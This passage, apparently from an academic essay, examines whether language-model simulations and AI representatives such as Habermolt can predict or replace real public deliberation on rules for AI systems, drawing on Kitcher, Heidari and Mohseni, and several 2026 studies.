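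Wali and Tayyab then replaced the policy briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points both among the voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and among those simulated by Gemini, more than three times the drop among real people who had deliberated. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated voters never met anyone, but articles on unrelated topics should not make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other.

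Wali and Tayyab suggest holding a small real poll first and using it to scale down the changes predicted by a model that exaggerates. This might work for a model that is always wrong in the same way. But when the questions named a party, GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more critical of the opposing party and far less critical of their own. Scaling down these changes would still leave the shift in views of the opposing party in the wrong direction.

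Other comparisons suggest that the difficulty goes beyond party politics, but some models perform better than others. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) studied 391 people who read short messages on three topics chosen because they were not closely tied to identity. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri of 54 models and 526 people who had deliberated in 24 real cases. That study's index measures how far people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policies. The people averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, though more than half of the models did about as well as people on average. Nobody had trained these models on transcripts of the deliberations, so better results may be possible.

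Even if a model predicted accurately on familiar subjects, it might not do so on new ones. Developers most need help with questions that few people have considered, such as whether an AI agent may report its user to the police. There is little past deliberation on such questions for a model to learn from or for researchers to check its predictions against.

A cheaper form of deliberation with real people may be a better use of money. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans talked with language models about policy questions from America in One Room and Meta's forums. Their opinions shifted much as participants' opinions had in the original deliberative polls. The similar shifts do not prove that both groups learned the same things, because the people who talked with models did not hear from other citizens, and AI systems are persuasive. But these people could at least report their own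 opinions after the conversations.

### Habermolt's AI representatives

*Habermolt* describes a public website meant to keep real people in charge of a deliberation without taking much of their time. An AI agent interviews its user and saves a written memory of the user's views. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks for deliberations where it judges it knows enough to represent the user. It submits an opinion, ranks the group statements and may write a statement of its own. The site picks the winning statement with the Schulze method. When a new statement appears, the site puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider their rankings.

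Users can correct their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them. By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

Agents that worked from memory tended to write similar opinions. Their opinions averaged 0.745 on a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.649 when an agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one deliberation, though, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the same words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that some of what they wrote came from the language model and not from the user.

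Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself, only eight ever revised an opinion their agent had given. The others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. When a user did revise an opinion, nothing on the site shows whether the agent had made a mistake or the user had changed their mind.

Habermolt's researchers used language models to compare its winning statements with those from nine other methods. The models judged that Habermolt's statements represented the agents' views best, though they were less specific than some of the others. However, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that the correlation between such judges' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4.

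Even an agent that represented its user perfectly would start from what the user thought on the day of the interview. The agent then reads and listens on the user's behalf, and the user learns nothing unless they come back to see what happened. In Kitcher's terms, Habermolt mostly collects raw preferences and combines them carefully. To represent a tutored preference, an agent would have to predict how its user's views would change, which the simulations above did badly.

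### Whether a perfect prediction would be enough

Heidari and Mohseni argue that AI should not choose research priorities for us even if it could predict people's values perfectly:

1. People's values are not fixed facts that an AI could simply discover. People form them, and give them authority, by deliberating.
2. A prediction supplies the result without the deliberation.
3. Therefore even a correct prediction lacks the authority that the deliberation would have given it.

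They compare this to an election, where an AI's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote even if it were certain to be right. They add that human control provides a check that doesn't depend on the AI. A related paper, *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), argues that language models cannot, even in principle, serve some democratic functions.

Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher for the view that people settle what is significant by deliberating, but his 2001 book fits their conclusion poorly. In passages quoted by Larroulet Philippi, Kitcher asks for institutions that "invariably lead to investigations that coincide" with the ideal choices, and denies that anyone has to hold the discussion. An AI that always predicted the verdict correctly would be such an institution. The word "invariably" sets a high standard of accuracy, since a few correct predictions could be luck, but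 it does not require people to participate.

Kitcher's later work gives them more support. Larroulet Philippi points out that parts of the 2011 book seem to favour actually following the procedure for simpler matters, such as rules for experiments on animals. A rule about how a chatbot discusses assisted dying is much closer to those than to a research agenda for the whole world. Kitcher also intends real people to use the method in *Moral Progress*.

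The election analogy is persuasive because voters already have a right to choose, and replacing their votes with a prediction would take it away. Chatbot users have no such vote, so if a company replaced its own guess about what people want with a much better prediction, nobody would lose any power they now have. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when current practice falls short, we should include more people in the deliberation instead of replacing it. This reply is strong for a few important rules but weak for thousands of small ones. They accept this, and would let people delegate routine choices if those people set the standards, can say why they endorse a proposal, and keep real power to reject it.

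Another difficulty, even if only the outcome matters, is that a deliberation may not have one predictable outcome. In the invented case about assisted dying, Ask first beat Both sides by a single point in the Borda count. In a perfect simulation, Ask first might win 550 of 1,000 runs and Both sides the other 450. Those figures could be accurate, and the developer still wouldn't know which policy to train. Somebody would have to decide, and the people affected have a better claim to do so than whoever ran the simulation.

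### What each reading would allow a developer to do

If matching the verdict is all that matters, a developer could in principle train its model on predicted verdicts without consulting anyone. It would first need a good reason to trust the predictions. It could test them by publishing them before a series of real assemblies met, keeping them from the participants until the end, and choosing questions unlike those in the training data. An independent body should run the test, because the developer would benefit from passing it. The models that Jang and colleagues tested would have failed. Passing would show only that a model could predict real assemblies, so critics could still argue that the assemblies had been badly informed or had left people out.

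If a choice gets its authority from the deliberation, a developer can use predictions to prepare for a deliberation but not to replace it. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinions, though they had no data to test this. A simulated nurse might mention the suicide forums before anyone wrote the briefing, and the organisers could then check whether the danger was real. For this purpose, it would not matter much if the simulated nurse voted differently from real nurses.

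On Heidari and Mohseni's view, real people could also let an AI predict what informed users would want in minor cases, such as the order for a lava cake, as long as they could see and overrule the results. They would still decide the rules that users cannot switch off. A developer that followed Kitcher's 2001 text could leave those rules to the AI too, once its predictions were reliable enough.
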